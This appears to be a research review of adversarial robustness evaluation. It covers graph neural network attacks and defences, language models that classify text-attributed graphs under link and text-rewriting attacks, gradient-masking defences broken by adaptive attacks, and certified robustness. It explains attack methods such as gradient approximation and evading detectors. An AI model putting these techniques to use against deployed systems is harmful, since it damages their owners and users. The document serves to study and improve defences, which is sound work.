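A company would normally tune a model before using it, but many attack papers test models with fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues tested the undefended models both with tuning and with fixed settings. Attack success differed by 5.2 points on average, and in individual comparisons it ranged from 18.5 points lower to 20.8 points higher on the tuned model.

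Whether tuning made a model more or less robust depended on the graph. On Cora and CiteSeer, SGA poisoning succeeded 15.3 percentage points more often against a tuned GIN than against one with fixed settings. On PubMed, Nettack with five changes succeeded about 18 points less often against a tuned GraphSAGE. Tuning selects settings for their accuracy on clean data, without regard to robustness.

The reported differences between two attacks or two defences are often smaller than the effect of tuning, so a new defence can appear better only because its designers tuned it and left the competing model at its default settings. Ngo and colleagues used each model's standard starting parameters and did not vary them, although earlier research suggests that these can also affect robustness.

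### A simple attack beats a leading defence

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change, it picks at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes not yet linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. This score is the sum of the absolute feature values of the neighbour and all the nodes around it. When the nodes are papers described by the words they contain, the score is roughly the number of words in that part of the graph.

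The baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on citation graphs, but it did much better against defences. Across three defences, three citation graphs and five budgets, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

Most of these wins, including 13 of the 19 in evasion, came against a single defence, GRAND, which trains on randomly thinned versions of the data and rewards consistent predictions. To show why this matters for the ranking of defences, the next table gives the success of evasion attacks that change one link on Cora, for an undefended GCN and eight of the defences.

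| Model | Average of seven attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7% | 32.1% (PR-BCD) |
| RobustGCN | 26.8% | 32.4% (PR-BCD) |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7% | 28.4% (baseline) |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5% | 24.7% (FGA, PR-BCD) |
| GCORN | 22.3% | 28.5% (baseline) |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8% | 24.8% (PGD) |
| RUNG | 18.6% | 22.8% (baseline) |
| GRAND | 16.3% | 34.1% (baseline) |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 8.4% (SGA, GOttack) |

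GRAND is the second-best defence by average result, and Ngo and colleagues describe it that way too. By worst result it ranks last, slightly behind the undefended GCN. None of the six published attacks reached 15% against GRAND, so without the baseline it would have looked very robust on this graph.

Even the figures in the right-hand column understate the danger, because a node that survives Nettack may fail under SGA, and an attacker can try both. All the figures would be higher if a node counted as robust only when it survived every attack, which is how RobustBench treats images.

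Ngo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the baseline's success. A link to a very well-connected node brings in a lot of unrelated information, and defences designed against carefully optimised attacks may not detect cruder ones. Their variants of the baseline support the first reason, since one that only adds links was often stronger than the full version. The choice of links also matters. The baseline beat purely random changes in 84% of settings, and by an average of 13.4 points against GRAND.

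The baseline also took only about two seconds to attack 50 PubMed nodes with one change each, while PGD took more than an hour. There is therefore little reason for a paper that proposes a complicated attack or defence to omit a comparison of this kind.

GNNGuard's lead on the citation graphs looks secure in this test. Its average error rate over all three graphs, with evasion and poisoning combined, rose from 5.5% with one changed link to 17.6% with five, while RobustGCN's rose from 28.8% to 55.6%. GRB calls RobustGCN "R-GCN", and on GRB's version of CiteSeer, GNNGuard also did better than R-GCN on its own. This part of the ranking therefore holds under two quite different protocols.

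The ranking of attacks against GNNGuard is much less reliable. With one link changed on Cora, the attacks' success rates ranged from 6.3% to 8.4%. That is a difference of about one node in 50, and results varied by roughly four percentage points between runs. Average ranks don't reflect how small the difference is, because they count a lead of one node the same as a lead of 20.

### When linked nodes have different labels

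In a citation graph, a paper on databases mostly cites other papers on databases. Such a graph is *homophilic*, meaning that linked nodes tend to share a label. In a *heterophilic* graph they often don't. In a payment network, for example, a fraudster's account may be linked mainly to the accounts of victims. A simple measure of homophily is

$$
h=\frac{\text{links between nodes with the same label}}{\text{all links}}
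$$

The two Wikipedia graphs are heterophilic. The table shows how often each attack fooled an undefended GCN in evasion with one changed link.

| Attack | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 13.3% | 23.5% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
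| Baseline | 13.2% | 24.9% | 21.9% |

On Cora, the six published attacks are within six points of one another, but on Squirrel they are 68 points apart, and Nettack has almost no effect. Ngo and colleagues give Nettack an average rank of 1.64 out of seven on homophilic graphs and 5.48 on heterophilic ones. In their detailed results for undefended models, Nettack falls even further, coming last in nearly every heterophilic setting, with an average rank of almost 7. FGA's average rank improved from 3.10 to 1.92. A developer who tested a model for a heterophilic network only with Nettack, the most established of these attacks, would badly overestimate its robustness.

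The Squirrel results also limit the finding about well-connected nodes, which comes from the three citation graphs. Squirrel has about 42 links per page, compared with about two per paper in Cora, yet changing a single link often fooled the GCN. In GRB's image graph, attacks also did more damage to nodes with many links. A large neighbourhood probably protects a node only if most of the neighbours point to its correct label.

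Additional changes increased attack success less on the heterophilic graphs than on the citation graphs. Across all undefended models, average attack success rose from 34.0% with one change to 46.9% with five on the heterophilic graphs, and from 27.8% to 52.2% on the citation graphs.

### A defence that deletes every link

GNNGuard weakens links between dissimilar nodes because an attacker is likely to have added them. In a heterophilic graph, many genuine links also connect dissimilar nodes. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every link. All seven attacks then had a 0% success rate at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning.

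A perfect score of this kind doesn't measure how well the defence tells false links from real ones. With all links removed, the model classifies each page by the page's own words, so an attack on links has no effect. The operator could get the same protection from an ordinary text classifier, without the graph.

The attack success rate doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when the defence deletes the links, because the test uses only nodes that the model already classifies correctly. The rate would still be 0% if deleting the links halved the model's accuracy. GRB's score includes clean accuracy, so it would reflect such a loss. Testers who report attack success for selected nodes should therefore also report clean accuracy and check how many links the defence has kept.

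On Squirrel, five attacks on GNNGuard all had a success rate of 35.73% with one changed link, and four of them had the same rate with five changed links. Since the extra changes made no difference to those four, the attacks probably didn't cause these errors, and the 35.73% probably doesn't measure robustness.

These ties also affect the ranking of attacks. The average ranks are consistent with breaking ties by the order in which the table lists the attacks. The baseline is listed first, so it ranks as the best attack against GNNGuard on Chameleon even though its success rate is zero.

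The other defences are also hard to rank on these graphs. RUNG kept attack success below 2% on average in evasion attacks with one change, and at 12% to 14% in poisoning attacks, so the main text calls it the best defence for heterophilic graphs. An appendix presents the same falling error rates as a sign that RUNG and GRAND break down on these graphs, apparently confusing attack success with defence success. The main text's interpretation of these figures is correct. But RUNG also weakens links between dissimilar nodes, so part of its low error rate may come from ignoring the graph, as GNNGuard's does.

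### Most attacks can't handle a large graph

OGB-Arxiv has 169,343 nodes, which is small compared with a real social network. Ngo and colleagues stopped any run that took longer than 120 hours. Only three of the seven attacks (SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline) completed the tests, and only on two undefended models.

FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store an entry for every possible pair of nodes. For this graph, that is about 28.7 billion entries, which need about 107 gibibytes at four bytes each, but the graphics cards had 44 gigabytes. Nettack fitted into memory but took about 21 minutes to choose one change for one target. SGA took about half a second because it uses only the part of the graph around the target.

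SGA was also the most effective of the three attacks. In evasion, changing one link fooled the GCN 36.7% of the time, and changing five fooled it 58.7% of the time. For GraphSAGE, the rates were 40.7% and 71.3%. GraphSAGE had been the most resistant undefended model on the citation graphs, so that ranking may not carry over to larger graphs either. The comparison is tentative because it uses only one data split and three attacks.

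The conclusions about Nettack and about all nine defences come from graphs with fewer than 20,000 nodes. GRB covers graphs of up to 659,574 nodes, but it uses injected nodes and a shared attack, so its results can't show whether those conclusions hold on larger graphs.

### Models that read the text on each node

The models discussed so far receive each node as a row of numbers. Newer models read the text attached to each node, such as a paper's abstract or a product review, and some can classify nodes in graphs they were not trained on. This ability is a step towards *graph foundation models*, which would work on many graphs without retraining. Because the newer models read text, an attacker can rewrite that text as well as change the links.

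Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, tested 13 such models. Those that needed training on graphs learned from a citation graph, a graph of products sold online, or both. All 13 then had to classify nodes in six other graphs without any labelled examples. The models fall into three groups:

- Four are based on graph networks. Most of them compare an embedding of the node with an embedding of each class description and pick the closest.
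- Four are language models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, that receive the text of the node and a description of its links in a prompt.
- Five turn the node and its surroundings into special tokens, which a language model then reads.

The attacker prepared every attack on a GCN surrogate. For the link attack, Zhang and colleagues used SGA with larger budgets for denser graphs, allowing one to five changes per node on Cora and 10 to 30 on the densest graphs. For the text attack, another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, rewrote the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. The table gives the average share of accuracy that each attack removed, the same measure as PromptBench's performance drop rate.

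| Type of model | Changed links | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 18.37% | 8.28% |
| Language model, graph as text | 3.10% | 21.19% |
| Language model, graph as tokens | 2.45% | 20.27% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each type of model is most vulnerable in the part of the data it relies on. This is plausible, because a language model that still has the clean text of a paper can classify it even if the citations are wrong, and a graph network can use neighbouring papers when one paper's text is misleading. Models based on graph networks were also especially vulnerable to injected nodes.

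The averages make the pattern look more consistent than it is, because some models were close to useless before the attack. LLaGA, which takes graph tokens as input, classified 14.8% of Cora papers correctly, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven subjects. On a two-class graph of Instagram users it scored 21.3%, far below guessing, and the strongest link attack raised this to 34.9%. The average counts that as a large gain, which offsets other models' losses. It also counts a fall from 0.27% to 0.18% for OFA, a graph-network model, as a loss of a third.

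*TrustGLM* (2025), an earlier test of language models on graphs, found the opposite for LLaGA. Changed links affected it more than any other model, reducing its accuracy by 43.07% on Cora under Nettack. The two results are compatible if LLaGA performs well on a graph it has trained on and near chance on an unfamiliar one. An attack can hardly reduce accuracy that is already near chance, so ZeroGAR's figures for LLaGA are not evidence of robustness.

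Results for the stronger models are easier to interpret. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles in ten classes, Llama 3.1 8B was 73.5% accurate on clean data, 66.0% under the strongest link attack and 42.2% under the strongest text attack. GraphCLIP, the best of the graph-network models, scored 69.5%, 52.9% and 44.2% on the same three tests. Llama lost less accuracy to changed links, as the averages suggest. But both models lost more accuracy to rewritten text than to changed links, so a graph network doesn't always protect a model from misleading text.

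The text results have a more serious problem. The attacker rewrote 23.3% of the test texts on average over the three budgets. A model that got all of these wrong and was otherwise unaffected would lose about 23.3% of its accuracy, and Llama lost 23.55%. Llama therefore seems to have failed on practically every rewritten text, which is suspicious because the attack was prepared on a different kind of model.

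A likely explanation is that many of the rewritten texts describe a different topic. In Zhang and colleagues' account of the attack, the instructions ask for a text of similar length and fluency that moves the prediction away from the current class, but they don't ask for the topic to stay the same. If an abstract about neural networks becomes one about genetic algorithms, the model should change its prediction. AdvGLUE's designers tried to solve this problem with crowd workers, and without such a check the 21% can't count as a measure of adversarial robustness. Changes of topic would also explain why the language models with better text understanding lost more than the older Vicuna-7B (over 22%, compared with 16%).

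Other evidence supports this broader pattern, at least for graph networks. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) examined graph networks whose node descriptions come from a language model. On PubMed, text attacks damaged these networks much less than link changes did, and left neighbouring nodes with similar descriptions. *TrustGLM* likewise found that models that rely more on text tend to be more vulnerable to text attacks.

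Zhang and colleagues also applied existing graph defences to the models in ZeroGAR. The defences didn't consistently improve robustness on unfamiliar graphs, and some lowered accuracy on clean data.

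## Do benchmark scores survive an attacker who adapts?

The altered texts in AdvGLUE, the face images in the 2025 challenge and the false nodes in GRB were all prepared without targeting the particular model under test. A defence that stops only the attacks the tester chose can do well on such tests without being robust. A defence can also do well against white-box attacks through *gradient masking*, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient to follow, so it fails to find damaging changes that do exist.

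### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks beat six of these completely and one partly, within the attack limits that the designers had set.

They found three causes of masking and a way around each:

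- Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. Compression barely changes a picture, so it is enough to calculate as if the step did nothing.
- Some defences behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is misleading for the next. The attacker averages over many runs.
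- Some defences process the image over and over, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker reformulates the search so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

The table compares accuracy under the designers' own attacks with accuracy under the adaptive ones.

| Defence | Data | Designers' attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
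| PixelDefend, which repairs images first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. At the same attack budget, adversarial training kept about 47% accuracy without the encoding and less with it, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The model with the encoding had trained on examples from a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

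In the designers' own tests, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while images prepared on a different model lowered it to 67%. This suggested a problem with the white-box attack, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, or a larger budget that doesn't raise the success rate.

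The ImageNet result for random resizing also adds to the doubt about the ℓ2 robustness that RobFR measured for the same defence on faces.

Two years later, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

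k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at any image is valid only very close to that image. With adversarial training added, the designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image.

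The designers considered transfer from a separately trained copy of the model the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robustness of 50% or less. The same limit applies to any benchmark that relies on transfer attacks.

### Seven graph defences under new attacks

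Research on graphs was slower to adopt adaptive attacks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences by method and chose seven to attack. They chose before running any experiments, so they couldn't favour defences that had proved weak.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between dissimilar nodes before training |
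| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the main patterns in the table of links |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data |
| GNNGuard | Weakens links between dissimilar nodes inside the model |
| RGCN | Represents uncertain node descriptions by a mean and a variance |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median |

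The seven include all three of the dedicated defences in GRB, which calls two of them GNN-SVD and R-GCN.

The attacks changed links in two citation graphs, Cora ML and CiteSeer, either after the model was trained (evasion) or before (poisoning). Some attacks targeted all test nodes together, and others targeted one node at a time. In the one-node tests, the number of links an attack could change grew with the number the node already had. Mujkanovic and colleagues also retuned each defence to be more robust without losing clean accuracy, so poor default settings can't explain the results.

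To compare defences across budgets, they measured how much better a model does than one that ignores the links altogether. If $c(b)$ is accuracy under the strongest attack found with budget *b*, and *a* is the accuracy of the model without links, the score for shared attacks is

$$
\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db
$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the defended model becomes no better than the one without links. Beyond that point, an operator would do better to discard the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the result so that 0% means no advantage over ignoring the links and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they use the ordinary area under the accuracy curve.

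These scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. Each score summarises results across many attack budgets, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under shared attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

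Part of the 40% may come from a more thorough search rather than from knowledge of the defence. In the one-node tests, the transferred attack was always Nettack, while the adaptive side used the best of several attacks. The comparison is fairer for shared attacks, where both sides could choose from several methods.

SVD-GCN did worst, with its accuracy falling below 24% after changes to only 2% of the links in Cora ML. Ordinary attacks use up their allowed changes on links that the defence filters out, and the filter also makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter, for the gradient calculation only, with a weight for each link that measures how well the link fits the graph's main patterns. The attack then added false links that would pass the real filter.

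The most effective attacks varied by defence. Adding links to well-connected nodes was especially effective against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Attackers on GRB's leaderboard can add nodes but can't delete existing links, so GNNGuard's unchanged accuracy there doesn't show that it can withstand deleted links.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. If one of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust, and nobody needs to design a special attack to show it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the graphs are adaptive only for the defences they were designed to beat. For a new defence, they amount to a transfer attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had contained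 no graphs designed against it.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) later repeated part of the experiment in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. They ran PGD directly on six of the seven defences and on RUNG, their own new defence. The table gives accuracy on target nodes in Cora ML. The budget is a percentage of the target's number of links.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% |
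|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links used | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN, undefended | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 14.0% |
| RGCN | 84.6% | 46.0% | 18.0% | 6.0% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
| GRAND | 84.0% | 47.3% | 18.7% | 7.3% |
| ProGNN | 84.7% | 47.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% |
| Soft-Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% |

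At the 20% budget, five of the older defences are within seven points of the undefended GCN, which is about the size of the error margins. GNNGuard's result is the most surprising because it clearly led in the tests by Ngo and colleagues. The two sets of tests use different graphs, targets and budgets, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but most of GNNGuard's advantage over a GCN disappears here at small budgets.

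RUNG ignores a link when the nodes at its ends differ by more than a set amount. Under heavy attack, it does about as well as a model that doesn't use links, and it keeps the benefit of the graph when there is no attack. But Hou and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and the results of Tramèr and colleagues are a reason to wait for outsiders to attack it before trusting these scores.

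### What the face and text scores can support

The organisers of the 2025 face challenge prepared their attacks on one ArcFace model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, show how much a score from a single surrogate model depends on the attack method. They prepared attacks on a ResNet-50, allowing changes of up to 16 colour levels. A basic iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but an Inception-v3 only 17.7% and a vision transformer 7.5%. GRA, a stronger transfer method, raised the last two rates to 81.9% and 46.3%. Testing only on a fixed set of images from the basic attack would therefore have greatly overstated the transformer's robustness.

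A good resilience score in the challenge is therefore evidence only that the system withstands a few attack methods prepared on that particular ArcFace model. A poor score is stronger evidence, because the failures are real whatever method produced them. An attacker who has the model can also still compute the gradient through the winning team's blur.

For detectors, the nearest evidence comes from ordinary image classification. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences, one of which adds random noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's scores change unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues altered each attack image until its scores nearly matched those of a clean image from another class, and they averaged over the random noise. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

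An attacker with access to a face detector could similarly try adding the detector's suspicion score to the quantity the attack minimises. This might be harder when the detector is a separate network, as in the challenge, because one change has to fool both models.

AdvGLUE has the same limitation, because its automatically generated examples are ones that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. A low score can show that a model mishandles wording that people understand, if the benchmark's stored answers are right. A high score means the model avoids many of the older models' mistakes. For newer models that read both text and images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale.

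### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests remain useful for finding faults quickly. Once someone has prepared the inputs, a developer can run them after every update without access to gradients or any skill in designing attacks. If a new version fails on inputs that the previous one handled, the update has probably broken something. Regression testing of this kind works even if the inputs aren't the worst case.

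Fixed tests also make comparisons easier because every model gets the same inputs, although those inputs may still suit some models better than others. The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for one on SVD-GCN. If they had stopped after a day, SVD-GCN might have looked like the better defence.

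Supporters of tests without adaptive attacks also argue that these tests are realistic. According to *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, the most common real case is a model that its owner has trained and deployed in secret. Ngo and colleagues likewise call their setting practical, with neither side knowing the other's model or strategy.

This is a fair description of many attackers. Someone who buys fake accounts to promote a shop probably won't study the social network's defences first. But secrecy may not last, as the GRB paper acknowledges in citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known. The paper answers that each attack on the leaderboard has to work against many defences at once, so nobody can tailor it to one of them. That makes the contest fair, but it doesn't help the owner of a single system whose attacker has only that system to beat.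 GRB also publishes its trained models, so anyone could run a white-box attack on the leading entries.

An attacker can also adapt without knowing the defence if the system answers queries. The brute-force attack that Mujkanovic and colleagues used tries every link change next to the target or its neighbours, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. It needs the model's outputs but not its gradients. In GRB's smallest graph, which has 2,680 nodes, the attack must try about 10,700 changes at each step for a target with three neighbours. A query limit would block this search, but a more efficient one might need far fewer queries. *Beware the Black-Box (2020)* tested nine image defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength.

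Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, both on a surrogate and directly on the defended models, and report only marginal differences. This is some evidence that adaptation may matter less than critics suggest, but only weak evidence that a custom attack would fail as well. Running a standard attack on a defended model doesn't remove the obstacles that the defence puts in its way. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rebuild parts of several defences before the gradients became useful. The PR-BCD result doesn't necessarily contradict the 40% drop, because the two experiments tested different things.

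The realism argument justifies using a score to estimate how well a system resists attackers who don't know the system, but not calling the system robust. The estimate may become too high once the defence is public or attackers can experiment with it.

### What would a better test cost?

Secret test sets stop developers from training on the answers. Somebody has to host the set and run every submitted model, and also limit repeated submissions because each score reveals a little about the hidden data. The protection ends when the set becomes public, as AdvGLUE's did in 2024. Secrecy also doesn't help detect gradient masking, because a defence that fails only under custom attacks will do equally well on hidden and published images if both were generated using the same surrogate model.

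Randomised suites, such as RobFace with its secret seed, make the exact test harder to memorise but require a new selection each time. They don't expose gradient masking if every selection comes from attacks on the same surrogate.

Regular updates deal better with outdated attacks, but the maintainers have to run each new attack on every listed model, including old ones whose code may no longer work. Otherwise, an old entry could keep a high rank only because it was never tested against the new attack. GRB's automatic updates were of little use once people stopped submitting attacks.

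Requiring adaptive evaluation addresses the main problem most directly. It takes hours or days of expert work per defence, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that no automatic procedure can replace it. Mujkanovic and colleagues make a defence's designers responsible for this evaluation. That is a reasonable start, but designers have little incentive to break their own work, and many of the 13 defences had already passed their designers' adaptive tests. Tests by independent attackers would be more convincing, but the attackers need the code and the trained model, which a company may not want to share. Reporting the time spent and the attacks that failed would help readers judge a high score.

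Formal certification avoids the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no change within the budget can alter the answer. A common method for images, *randomised smoothing*, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p* > ½, that answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

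$$
R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)
$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58, slightly more than RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

The system has to estimate *p* by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, it must classify at least 688 noisy copies and get the same answer on all of them, so one classification takes hundreds of times as much computation. More noise increases σ but makes the image harder to classify, so *p* tends to fall. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the certified distances are typically smaller than changes people can't see. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that certificates for graphs cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest attack budgets.

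A certificate also covers only changes within a set budget, and it guarantees that the model's answer won't change, even if that answer is wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which researchers designed to defeat certified defences. An attacker can exceed the budget with a change that still looks natural, and a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover an attacker wearing patterned glasses.

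For text, a certificate can guarantee a mistake. A system certified to give the same answer whenever someone replaces a single word must give "The plot is never dull" and "The plot is always dull" the same label, so one of the labels will be wrong.
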